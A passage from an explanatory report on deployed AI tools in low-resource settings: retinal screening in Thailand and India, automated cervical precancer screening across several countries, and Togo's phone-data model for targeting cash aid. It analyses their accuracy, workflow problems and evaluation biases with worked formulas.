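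The internet connection also caused delays, because the system ran on Google's servers and the clinic had to upload every photograph. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and that some clinics had to reschedule appointments during outages. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. Upload speed alone does not explain so few screenings, since two photographs per patient would take two to three minutes to upload, which is fast enough for 40 to 60 patients in two hours. Outages and retakes probably took up much of the remaining time.

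The system also helped in some clinics, where nurses could tell patients about a positive result at once and referrals went out sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review about one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Patients did not seem to mind that software was reading their photographs, and cared more about how the visit went.

During the study, Google's researchers changed the rule that had caused the most trouble, which covered ungradable images. Eye specialists began to review these images together with the patients' medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Google also held design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at sites where it planned to introduce the system.

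Okolo argues that Google should have used these methods before deployment and blames the failures on a poor understanding of how the clinics already worked. The criticism is partly fair, because Google could have collected a week of ordinary photographs from each clinic, run them through the gradability check and timed a few uploads without affecting any patient's care. But Google did send researchers into eleven supervised clinics before offering the system widely, and it published what they found, which is more than most of the projects in Heeks's surveys did.

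### What a poor photograph costs

Suppose that a clinic screens 100 patients, of whom 10 have the disease. The system catches 95 percent of cases when the photograph is gradable. One photograph in five is ungradable, whatever the patient's condition, and the clinic refers all of those patients to a specialist. Only half of them go. If everyone whom the system flags does see the specialist, and the specialist misses nothing, then:

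cases found = cases × [(1 − u) × s + u × a]

Here u is the share of patients with ungradable photographs, s is the sensitivity on gradable ones, and a is the share of patients referred for a poor photograph who attend. Eight of the 10 people with the disease have a gradable photograph, and the system detects 7.6 of them. The other two are referred, and one of them attends. The program therefore finds 8.6 of the 10 cases, compared with the 9.5 expected from the published sensitivity alone.

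Poor photographs change the workload more than the number of cases found. If the system also clears 95 percent of healthy patients with gradable photographs, it flags 7.6 people correctly and 3.6 wrongly. Another 20 are referred because their photographs can't be graded, and 18 of them are healthy. Poor photographs therefore account for 20 of about 31 referrals, in a country that wanted the system because it had too few specialists.

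The assumption that poor photographs are equally common among sick and healthy patients probably overstates how many cases the program would find. Cataracts blur the photographs, and *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* reports that they are common in poorer countries. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease of some kind. If 30 percent of the people with retinopathy had ungradable photographs, the program would find about 8.2 cases. The high rate of eye disease among these patients also means that many referrals for a poor photograph are worthwhile, even when the patient turns out to have a cataract and no retinopathy.

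Attendance matters most. If only half of the patients the system flags saw the specialist, the program would find 4.8 cases, and raising sensitivity from 95 to 100 percent would add only 0.2.

We can also use the formula to estimate the effect of Google's change to the protocol. If specialists can read half of the rejected photographs remotely, they find one of the two remaining cases without asking anyone to travel. The other patient gets a referral and has an even chance of going, so the total rises to 9.1. However, some patients have to wait for a specialist's answer, as they did before the system arrived.

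Another option is to loosen the gradability threshold, so that the system grades more poor photographs instead of referring those patients. This finds more cases whenever the system's sensitivity on poor photographs is higher than the attendance rate, which is 50 percent in this example. The published sensitivity would then fall, because the calculation would include harder photographs, even though the program would find more disease. But a patient who skips an appointment at least knows they may have the disease, while one who wrongly gets the all-clear may not come back for a year. The choice of threshold depends on local attendance, which can't be determined from the photographs.

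### Accuracy in live use

The parallel study followed patients at nine primary care sites in the national program from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 7,651 patients who got the system's result during their visit. A regional retinal specialist also read every image, as a safeguard against the system's mistakes, and the researchers compared both sets of readings with those of a separate panel of specialists.

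| Vision-threatening disease | System | Regional retinal specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all correct readings) | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the other two differences were not. On the archived photographs, the system's sensitivity and specificity for the same group of conditions had been 93 and 98 percent, so its accuracy fell only slightly with live patients. The study excluded people whose eyes the nurse could not photograph at all and people already diagnosed with advanced disease. Such exclusions can make a system look more accurate than it is, but here the analysis left out only about 4 percent of the people considered.

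Engadget reported in 2020 that the system did not perform as well in real life as in the laboratory. That is true of the service but misleading about the algorithm, whose accuracy Beede and her colleagues had not set out to measure. An algorithm can be right 94.7 percent of the time in a clinic that gets through only ten patients in two hours. The prospective study estimated how often a reading was correct, while the fieldwork looked at how many patients got a reading, how long they waited and what burden a referral placed on them. In the formula above, the prospective study supplied s, and the fieldwork was about u and a.

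A specialist read every photograph in this study, which protected patients but made the conditions unusual, since Thailand wanted the system because it had too few specialists to do this. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022), a commentary published with the results, points out that the national program's usual graders are not retinal specialists, so a cheaper arrangement that paired the system with those graders might produce more false alarms. It calls the expected gains in attendance and efficiency "implied but unproven" and adds that a patient with a referral may find no specialist care available. However, the usual graders had caught only 60 percent of vision-threatening cases in the archived photographs, so the system's advantage over them would be larger than the table suggests.

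### Six hundred thousand patients in India

The longest record of the system in ordinary use comes from the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In 2018, Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large eye-care network and already a Google research partner, agreed with Google and its sister company Verily to use the system for screening. It has since screened more than 600,000 people this way. About once a quarter, the partners drew a random sample of photographs and had three American ophthalmologists regrade each one. Brant and colleagues report on 4,537 of these photographs, each from a different patient, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023.

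Among the gradable photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0 percent and a specificity of 96.4 percent for severe or proliferative retinopathy. It underrated four such cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. The researchers therefore give the rate of clinically important misses as zero. For the wider group of vision-threatening conditions, which includes edema, the rate was 3.7 percent.

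The system missed none of the 146 cases of severe or proliferative disease in the sample, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could still be about 2 percent. The researchers estimate that it has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this advanced, and 2 percent of that number is more than 400 people. They also excluded photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which are likely to be the difficult ones. If no specialist could grade a photograph, the patient could not count as a miss. Even so, this is strong evidence that the readings stayed accurate through several years of routine work, with three makes of camera and more than a third of the patients at rural sites.

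Poor photographs were as common as they had been in Thailand. The system classed 20.9 percent of the sample as ungradable for retinopathy, while the ophthalmologists classed 13.1 percent as ungradable, so they could probably read some of the photographs it rejected. The clinics already allowed up to three attempts per eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. The system could not grade 32.5 percent of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9 percent from younger patients. It classed 947 photographs as ungradable and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. Both results led to a referral, so poor photographs were a more common reason for referral than retinopathy.

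Aravind was better able than the Thai clinics to handle those patients. At its hospitals, an ophthalmologist examined everyone anyway. At its smaller vision centers, a technician examined patients' eyes and an ophthalmologist reviewed the results remotely. Only the diabetes clinics relied entirely on the photograph and the system. Brant and colleagues do not report how many of the referred patients went to their appointments, or how many kept their sight.

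These results come from one system used with fixed cameras, and other setups have done worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a trial of a different model, which its developers in Singapore had built on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers in 20 regions of India went from house to house and photographed undilated eyes with a handheld camera. The model flagged 63 percent of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30 percent of the eyes it flagged needed one. Differences between devices have caused similar problems with photographs of the cervix.

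### Licensing and expansion

In October 2024, Google licensed the system to two Indian organizations, Forus Health and AuroLab, and to the Thai company Perceptra. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* sets a goal of six million screenings over ten years, free to patients, once the partners have local regulatory approval. Perceptra's share is about one million, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). Google is also working with the Thai health ministry on a cost-effectiveness analysis, which Yuan and Lee had asked for.

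The connection problem may have a technical solution. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes running a small model on the clinic's own equipment to sort photographs and upload only those that seem to need a referral. The paper cites the Thai outages as a reason for the design, but it reports tests only on a public set of images. A clinic using the system would still need a way to handle photographs that no model can grade.

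*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that the system had performed more than one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026. The total was about 600,000 when Google announced the licenses, so screening has since run at roughly half the pace required for six million in ten years, although the partners needed time to get approval. Like One Laptop per Child's count of laptops delivered, the number measures how far the technology has spread. If the system could not grade the photographs of a fifth of those million people, as in the Indian sample, about 200,000 left without a reading, and their benefit depended on a specialist seeing them afterwards.

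## Cervical cancer screening from photographs

Google's eye-screening system was about as accurate with live patients as on archived photographs. A system that looks for early signs of cervical cancer also had an excellent initial result on archived photographs, but it did not perform as well with other cameras. Its developers published its faults in 2021 and rebuilt it. In nine countries, the new version has since helped to separate women at high risk from those at low risk, but nobody has yet shown that it prevents cancer.

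### Precancer and how clinics look for it

Cervical cancer kills more than 300,000 women a year, about 90 percent of them in poorer countries. Nearly every case begins with a lasting infection by one of the high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), a very common virus that usually does no harm. In a small share of infected women, cells on the cervix develop into precancer, a lesion likely to become cancer if untreated. Screening aims to find precancer so that a health worker can destroy it with a heated probe or cut it out. A pathologist confirms the diagnosis by examining a tissue sample under a microscope.

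An HPV test looks for the virus's DNA in a sample that a woman can collect herself. According to *The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* (Desai, Befano and colleagues, 2021), a negative result means almost no risk of cancer for five years. A positive result is much less informative, because most infected women have no precancer and need no treatment. Most low-income countries cannot yet afford to test everyone.

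Many of their clinics rely on visual inspection with acetic acid (VIA) instead. A nurse or midwife wipes the cervix with dilute acetic acid (essentially vinegar), waits two or three minutes and looks for patches that have turned white. The method is cheap, and the patient can often get treatment on the same visit. But harmless changes can look much like precancer, and health workers differ widely in how well they tell the two apart. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the sensitivity of VIA ranged from 22 to 91 percent and its specificity from 47 to 99 percent.

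Automated visual evaluation (AVE) is meant to make this judgment more consistent. A neural network analyzes a photograph of the cervix and returns a score or category indicating whether precancer is likely.

### The 2019 result

The first version of AVE came from a study that began in 1993 in Guanacaste, Costa Rica. Researchers screened 9,406 women by several methods, followed them for seven years and then used a tumor registry to find cancers for up to 18 years. This showed them which women later developed precancer or cancer. They also digitized more than 60,000 photographs and used them to train the network.

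*An Observational Study of Deep Learning and Automated Evaluation of Cervical Images* (2019) reports the model's accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots a test's sensitivity against its rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with precancer than to a randomly chosen woman without it. A coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect test 1.0. The model's AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for the experts who had read the same kind of photographs during the original study and 0.71 for Pap smears, in which a specialist examines cells under a microscope.

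AVE seemed well suited to a smartphone. A health worker doing VIA already has the cervix in view, so taking a picture adds little work, and a phone can show the result while the patient is still in the room. The National Cancer Institute, the American agency that co-led the work, said in a press release, *AI approach outperformed human experts in identifying cervical precancer*, that AVE had "the potential to revolutionize cervical cancer screening" and that health workers could use it on a cell phone with minimal training. It also said that the team still had to train the model on more cameras and populations. The journal article was more cautious and supported considering AVE for modern digital cameras.

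The Costa Rican photographs were very different from those a busy clinic would produce. Hu and colleagues point out that a small team of highly trained nurses took them with a cerviscope, a discontinued film camera with a fixed focus and a ring light. An early test on phone photographs (Xue, Novetsky and colleagues, 2020) avoided some of the difficulty by removing poor-quality images, which left 7,587 from 3,221 women. It also compared the model's results with cancer specialists' opinions rather than tissue samples, so a model could do well by copying the specialists' mistakes.

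### What the developers found wrong

Mark Schiffman of the National Cancer Institute, senior author of the 2019 study, also co-wrote the 2021 critique with Desai and others. They wrote that companies were already selling similar products with little evidence that they worked.

Some of the high scores came from testing models on images that had also been used to adjust them. Developers normally divide their photographs into three sets: a training set that the model learns from, a validation set that they check it against repeatedly while adjusting it, and a test set that they leave untouched until the end. Because the adjustments favor whatever works on the validation set, the score there is too high. Desai and colleagues demonstrated this with another model trained on Costa Rican photographs. Its AUC was 0.94 on the validation set and 0.86 on images that the team had held back. The difference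 shows how much a score can fall without any change of clinic, camera or country, though the true figure for the 2019 model was not necessarily 0.86.

The choice of patients can also inflate a model's score. When a test set contained only obvious precancers and obviously healthy women, the model separated them easily. When the set also included ambiguous cases, such as minor HPV-related changes, the two groups' scores overlapped. Specialists disagree on these cases, and health workers most need help with them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection*, a review of similar systems, found that most studies had used small sets of highly selected images that did not reflect how rare the disease is.

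The model's result could also change from normal to precancer if the camera moved slightly between two consecutive photographs of the same woman, even though the pictures looked the same to a person. Researchers call a model repeatable if it gives nearly the same result for the same woman under the same conditions. Measuring repeatability requires a second photograph but no diagnosis. The Costa Rican archive held about two usable pictures for most women, so the team could have measured repeatability before announcing the 2019 result.

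A model compares patterns of pixels, which differ between cameras. If it is trained on images from one camera, it may learn features of that camera's lens, lighting or image processing that have nothing to do with disease. In 2021, Desai and colleagues reported that no automated visual evaluation (AVE) model could yet read photographs accurately regardless of which device took them.

The early models could not reject a photograph. When the team tried one on phone pictures from Nigeria, it returned "negative" for a badly blurred image, one that did not show a cervix, and one in which a polyp blocked the view of the cervix. Google's eye system did reject photographs it could not grade, but this caused other problems in Thai clinics.

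### Why AVE became a second test

Even without these faults, AVE would have produced many false alarms as a first screening test, because precancer is rare. Desai and colleagues put its prevalence at about 1 percent among women in general, 2.5 percent among women with HIV and more than 5 percent among women who test positive for HPV. As with the tuberculosis model that moved from miners to townspeople, the share of positive results that are correct, known as the positive predictive value, falls with prevalence:

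positive predictive value = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

Here p is the prevalence, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women with a test that has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 85 percent.

| Share of women with precancer | Precancers flagged | Other women flagged | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 149 of 990 | 6% |
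| 6% | 54 of 60 | 141 of 940 | 28% |

An HPV test can raise the prevalence from the first row to the second by screening out women who are almost certainly healthy. If all 1,000 women in the first row took the test and 167 tested positive, including all 10 with precancer, the clinic would photograph only those 167. AVE would flag 9 women with precancer and about 24 without, so 33 women would need treatment or further tests instead of 158.

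This calculation somewhat favors AVE because it assumes the same specificity in both groups. Women with HPV have more visible abnormalities, including harmless ones, and are harder to classify. If specificity fell to 75 percent among them, only 19 percent of positive results would be correct. In Zambia, Hu and colleagues found that their version of AVE had an AUC of 0.91 among women in general and 0.87 among those with high-risk HPV. Desai and colleagues warned developers not to assume that a model built for one of these tasks would work for the other.

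They concluded that AVE was best suited to triage, or deciding which HPV-positive women need treatment. In its 2021 guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO) also recommended HPV testing as the first step where countries could manage it. But starting with an HPV test removed much of AVE's original appeal, because a clinic now needed swabs, a test kit and somewhere to process samples, as well as a phone.

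Hu and colleagues still see a use for AVE as a first test where HPV testing is unavailable. In Zambia, it had a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 86 percent, while a WHO review put VIA at 66 and 87 percent. However, they took tissue samples only from women in whom a nurse had seen a white patch. They treated everyone else as healthy, so a precancer missed by both the nurse and the model counted as a correct negative. This problem, called verification bias, makes sensitivity look too high. In a follow-up study, the researchers sent all HPV-positive women for tissue examination and have already seen signs that the true sensitivity is lower.

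### Rebuilding the model

The next version drew on 17,013 photographs of 9,462 women from five studies in Costa Rica, the United States and Europe. Of these women, 1,056 had precancer or cancer. In *Reproducible and clinically translatable deep neural networks for cervical screening*, Ahmed, Befano and colleagues (2023) trained many models with different designs and eliminated the worst in stages. They compared the designs on repeatability first, then compared the accuracy of those that passed. In the last stage, they measured how much each remaining model added to the information from a woman's HPV type, since some types are much more dangerous than others.

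The winning model sorted images into three classes: normal, a "gray zone" for uncertain cases, and precancer or worse. Training penalized it more for confusing normal with precancer or worse than for confusing either with the gray zone. It also used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off and combines the results. On a second set of held-back images, the team compared it with a similar model that had only two classes and did not use dropout.

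| Error | Two-class model | Rebuilt model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite results for two photographs of the same woman | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Precancer or cancer classed as normal | 32.2% | 5.9% |
| Normal classed as precancer or cancer | 20.7% | 4.2% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers counted. A woman whose two photographs fall on either side of a boundary now gets "normal" and "gray zone," which do not count as opposite results. A precancer in the gray zone does not count as a missed case either, although someone still has to examine the woman. Adding the third category alone, without dropout, reduced opposite results to about 1 percent. But the model's scores also became steadier. The typical range of differences between the scores for two photographs of the same woman shrank from 62 to 24 percent of the scale, which a change in categories alone cannot explain.

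The evidence that AVE improves on HPV typing alone was less secure. Among HPV-positive women in the Costa Rican study, adding AVE to HPV type raised the AUC from about 0.72 to 0.89. Among HPV-positive women from all five studies, it raised the AUC by only 0.02, to 0.68. Ahmed and colleagues prefer the Costa Rican figure because the other women mostly came through referral clinics, where disease is more common than in ordinary screening. This is reasonable, but the best result again came from Guanacaste. The team had also used the same images to rank the models, so the figure has some of the optimistic bias that Desai and colleagues had warned about.

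### A new phone and a new country

Portability, or how well a model works on a device or in a place it was not trained for, needed a separate test. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, tested the rebuilt model on photographs from 580 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. All the photographs were taken with the Samsung Galaxy J8, a phone whose images the model had not been trained on.

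Changing the camera hurt the model's performance more than changing the country did. The original model performed worse on the phone pictures than on its own test set. When the team retrained it with phone pictures from every country except Bolivia, it did well on the pictures of Bolivian women. However, only 15 of those women had precancer, so the evidence that AVE works in countries it wasn't trained on is weak.

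Retraining the model helped, but it required pictures from many new patients. With phone pictures from 65 women added to the training set, the model still misclassified 66 percent of 230 test women. With pictures from 350 women added, the error rate fell to 28 percent. Some of that gain may be misleading. Of the 219 women with precancer, 154 came from Brazil, and every woman from Brazil had precancer, so the model could have improved partly by learning to recognize pictures from the Brazilian clinic.

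Repeatability stayed high throughout. Even the retrained model that was wrong about 66 percent of women never put two photographs of the same woman in opposite categories. Testing repeatability can therefore rule out a model but cannot establish that it is accurate.

The Zambian study provides a cleaner comparison of devices. It ran in eight public clinics between 2019 and 2021, and during that time the researchers switched from the Galaxy J8 to another inexpensive Samsung phone, the A21s. A model trained on A21s images had an AUC of 0.91 on that phone and 0.79 on the J8, even though both phones were made by Samsung and used in the same study. A model trained on 1,041 J8 images and 197 A21s images did as well on the A21s as one trained on 790 A21s images alone, so the older images cut the number of new ones needed by about three quarters.

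Hu and colleagues call portability between devices "still an unsolved problem" and note that phone models go out of production quickly. A health ministry that bought automated visual evaluation (AVE) for one phone might have to collect hundreds of new photographs, some showing confirmed precancers, each time the manufacturer replaced that model. Hu and colleagues suggest a dedicated medical camera with fixed hardware as an alternative, provided it stays affordable.

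### Testing in nine countries

The HPV-Automated Visual Evaluation (PAVE) Consortium, a group of researchers and clinics working with the National Cancer Institute, chose a dedicated handheld camera called the Iris. Its study covers Brazil, Cambodia, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Eswatini, Honduras, Malawi, Nigeria and Tanzania. Each woman collects her own sample for a low-cost HPV test, which sorts the dangerous types of the virus into four groups by risk. Women who test negative need nothing more. Those who test positive are photographed and give a tissue sample, whether or not a nurse sees anything wrong. Taking tissue from all of them should greatly reduce the verification bias of the Zambian study. AVE then classes the photograph as normal, indeterminate or severe.

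Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues reported the first results, from 1,832 HPV-positive participants, in *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping* (2025). They found that HPV type and AVE each helped to predict precancer independently of the other. In *Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (2026), De Sanjosé and the PAVE Consortium report on the 50,450 women aged 25 to 49 whom the clinics had enrolled, of whom 7,535 were HPV-positive and had complete data.

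Among those 7,535, the risk of severe precancer or cancer was 5.9 percent for women without known HIV and 12.2 percent for women with HIV. Combining HPV type with AVE showed much larger differences in risk. The risk was 1.8 percent for women who had only the least dangerous types of HPV and a photograph that AVE rated normal. It was 42.6 percent for women with HIV who had HPV 16, the most dangerous type, and a photograph that AVE rated severe. A clinic that can treat only a few women could use this ranking to decide whom to treat first.

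AVE accounts for only part of that range, since the two extreme groups also differ in HPV type and HIV status. The fairest measure of what the photograph adds is the difference in risk between normal and severe results among women with the same HPV type and HIV status. The lowest-ranked women have a risk of 1.8 percent, which is low for HPV-positive women but still above the roughly 1 percent that Desai and colleagues give for women in general. Whether to send one of them home depends on how easily she can come back, and nobody knows how long a normal AVE result remains reassuring.

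Missing data are a more serious source of uncertainty. In PAVE, 27 percent of women without known HIV tested positive for HPV, as did 36 percent of women with HIV. At those rates, at least 13,600 of the 50,450 women should have been positive, but the analysis includes little more than half of those positive women. Some may not have returned for the examination, while others may have had no usable photograph or tissue sample, or may still have been waiting for results. If women at high risk were more likely to drop out, the estimated risks could be too low. In routine use, women who did not come back would also go untreated.

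PAVE has shown that the combined test can rank women by risk with a new camera in nine countries, which is far stronger evidence than the 2019 result. It has not shown that fewer women get cancer. Clinicians did not receive the AVE results in this phase, so the study could not test whether they would trust the results or treat different women because of them. According to Desai and colleagues, a very common reason screening programs fail is that women who test positive are not treated. Measuring the effect on cancer would take many years, but a study could measure much sooner how many women with precancer are treated and how many without it are treated unnecessarily.

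### Midwives in Bangladesh and Uganda

A field study of SAKHI Manipal, a device similar to AVE but separate from it, gives some idea of what clinicians might face. The device is a modified Motorola phone from the Manipal Academy of Higher Education in India. It shows a red light if a woman needs further examination and a green light if it finds nothing wrong. Its developers trained it on 102 photographs labeled by one expert, whereas Desai and colleagues recommend at least hundreds for each category. In laboratory tests, it was 98 percent accurate.

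*Applying an AI Decision Support Device During Cervical Cancer Screening* (Koot, Kabukye and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 midwives used the device on 1,183 HPV-positive women, most of them in Uganda. A panel of gynecologists reviewed a sample of the photographs and found an abnormality in about 13 percent of those they could assess. The share was 20 percent among women who got a red light from the device and 9 percent among women who got a green light, so the result gave the midwives very little information. The midwives' own judgment was better, since the panel agreed with 31 percent of their positive findings. But their sensitivity was 62.5 percent, down from 80 percent in an earlier test on a computer screen. These figures measure agreement with experts looking at pictures, not with tissue samples.

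The panel and the developers rejected 38 of the 285 photographs in the sample as too dark, blurred or badly positioned, or because mucus or the angle hid part of the cervix. The device had given a result for all 38, and 18 of those results were green. Desai and colleagues had described the same fault five years before. No woman's care depended on the green results, because the device was not approved as a medical product and the midwives had to record their own finding before seeing its result.

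Taking a good picture was difficult because a midwife had to hold the phone steady, zoom in and perform the examination at the same time. The developers tried attaching the phone to the speculum, the instrument that holds the vagina open, but the combination was too heavy, so in most places an assistant operated the phone. This extra person helps explain why an examination cost about $20 in Uganda, compared with less than $6 in Bangladesh, where wages were also lower. In a small pilot with a research assistant in the room, this cost could easily have gone unnoticed.

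The phone ran the model without an internet connection and kept working through power cuts. The developers had disabled its Wi-Fi and SIM card to protect patients' privacy, so midwives who wanted a second opinion had to transfer the pictures to a computer by cable, and sometimes travel to find one with a connection. Nearly all the women surveyed trusted the treatment they received, but only about half of those asked in Uganda trusted an assessment by the device.

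In Uganda, the panel and the developers rejected 17.5 percent of the photographs, compared with 2.6 percent in Bangladesh. Koot and colleagues blame weaker preparation and supervision, and report that the rate fell after more training. They also propose an orange light that would make the midwife retake a poor picture before the device gives a result. This would prevent false reassurance from unusable photographs, but it would also mean retakes and leave some patients without a result, as in the Thai eye clinics.

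## Finding poor households from mobile phone data

The eye and cervical screening systems assessed patients who had come to a clinic. In 2020, the government of Togo used a model to identify poor people from their phone use, without meeting them. The model was more accurate than the other rules available to the government, but it missed more than half of the poorest phone users, and its data did not include people without phones. Other research has examined how quickly poverty models go out of date and what happens when people learn which behavior a model rewards.

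### How Togo chose recipients

Togo is a West African country of about 8 million people, more than half of whom live below the international poverty line. In April 2020, after pandemic lockdowns stopped many of them from working, the government launched an emergency cash program called Novissi. People applied by phone and received payments through mobile money. The government had no registry of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not covered wealth. But it had a recent list of voters and their occupations, so it began by paying about 510,000 informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital.

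For the next phase, the government and the charity GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They could afford to pay about 29 percent of those who registered. The researchers who designed the selection method describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022).

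The researchers ranked the cantons using satellite images. As *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* explains, a model can learn how images relate to wealth in places with household surveys, then estimate wealth in places without them. An existing model, trained on surveys from neighboring countries, estimated wealth for every 2.4-by-2.4-kilometer square of Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates across each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people.

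The researchers ranked people using phone company records, which give the time and length of each call, the two numbers and the cell tower, with similar details for texts, mobile data and mobile money. They calculated roughly 850 to 1,040 features for each subscriber, such as how many contacts a person had and how many cell towers they used. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who seemed to live in the eligible cantons and asked 8,915 of them about their households and belongings. The researchers used the answers to train a machine-learning model to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use, then scored every subscriber with it.

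A 40-minute phone interview is too short to record everything a household consumes, so the researchers estimated consumption with a proxy means test, a formula that here used 12 easily collected facts about a household's members and assets. They had fitted the formula to an earlier in-person survey, where it explained 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The phone model was therefore trained to predict another model's estimate of poverty. Its scores had a correlation of 0.41 with that estimate. Features recording where people made their calls reached 0.35 on their own, so much of the model's predictive power came from location.

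### How many of the poorest the model missed

Aiken and colleagues compared the methods by their exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 percent whom a method fails to select. They tested the rural program on data from the phone survey, treating the proxy means test as the true measure of poverty. They also simulated a national program using the in-person survey of 2018 and 2019, which measured consumption directly.

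| Method of selection | Exclusion error, rural program | Exclusion error, simulated national program |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
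| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The government had been considering selecting people by area. The researchers report that the phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with that approach, but these are relative changes. In the rural program, for every 100 people in the poorest 29 percent, the model reached 8 more than selection by prefecture would have and 14 more than selection by canton, but it still missed 53. Each method selected as many people as there were in the poorest 29 percent, so 53 percent of those the model selected were outside that group. Most of them were not well off either, because about three quarters of the people surveyed lived on less than $1.90 a day.

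The phone model's advantage was smaller in the national simulation, where paying farm workers would have worked slightly better. Restricting that simulation to rural areas improved the model's standing against the other methods. Geography separates rich from poor less well when everyone lives in a poor rural area, so phone records can add more. The researchers had also trained the model to predict the same proxy means test that they used to judge it in the rural result, which could have inflated that result, but switching the national simulation to the same measure did little to improve the model's standing.

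The methods in the last three rows of the table required a recent registry of every household, which Togo did not have. With a registry, their exclusion errors would have been 4 to 13 percentage points lower than the phone model's. The 37 percent for the proxy means test is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey. Such formulas can also be much weaker elsewhere. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that, across nine African countries, standard regressions on survey data explained from 12 percent (Ethiopia) to 50 percent (Burkina Faso) of the variation in living standards.

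All these figures describe who would get the money. The researchers estimated the benefit to society using a standard economic formula in which a dollar is worth more to a poorer person. They did not measure what recipients gained from the cash.

### People who leave no data

The table covers only people with an active phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, 65 percent of respondents owned a phone. In rural areas, the share was 71 percent among men and 33 percent among women. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for households that did not. Some households that gave no number may have had a phone and kept the number private. A test among phone owners therefore leaves out many of the people an anti-poverty program most needs to reach, and their absence does not count as an error.

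The same gap affects the researchers' check for unfairness. They found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and its errors did not fall significantly more on any one ethnic group. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) adds that accuracy varied between regions. These comparisons leave out women without phones, and rural women were less than half as likely as rural men to own one.

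Applicants needed a phone, a voter card, a SIM card that had been in use between March and September 2020, and enough reading ability to complete a text menu, which took four attempts on average. Aiken and colleagues estimate that of 100 registered voters in the eligible cantons, about 40 tried to register for the program and 29 succeeded. Phone records existed for about 73 percent of registrations, which leaves 21 people with a poverty score. If the poorest voters passed these stages at the same rates as everyone else, and the model correctly selected 47 percent of those who remained, 10 out of every 100 of the poorest voters would have received money.

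This calculation is rough because the same people may face several of these obstacles, but it shows where improvement was possible. A perfect model would have raised the number from 10 to 21. Getting every eligible voter to try to register would have raised it to about 25 with the same model, although the program would have needed a larger budget. Registration stayed open for months after the period these estimates cover. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that 485,977 SIM cards were registered between November 2020 and August 2021, of which 49,083 qualified for five monthly payments.

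### How poverty models go out of date

Togo's model was new when the program expanded. In tests with a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were truly poor fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the model had gained over selection by area.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) studies the same problem in proxy means tests, which more than 50 countries use. Governments usually update the tests every five to eight years. The household data may go out of date because a family has grown or sold its motorcycle since the last visit. The formula may also go out of date. If radios become cheap, for example, owning one no longer suggests that a family is better off.

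To separate the two effects, the researchers used surveys that had returned to the same households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda. They fitted a formula to one round of a survey, applied it to the household data from another, and compared the resulting ranking with actual consumption in the same or a later round. By varying the two delays separately, they could estimate how much each contributed:

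loss of accuracy = (D × u) + (M × v) + (I × u × v)

Here u is the number of years since the household data were collected, and v is the number since the formula was fitted. D and M are the yearly losses from these two delays, respectively, and I accounts for any interaction between them.

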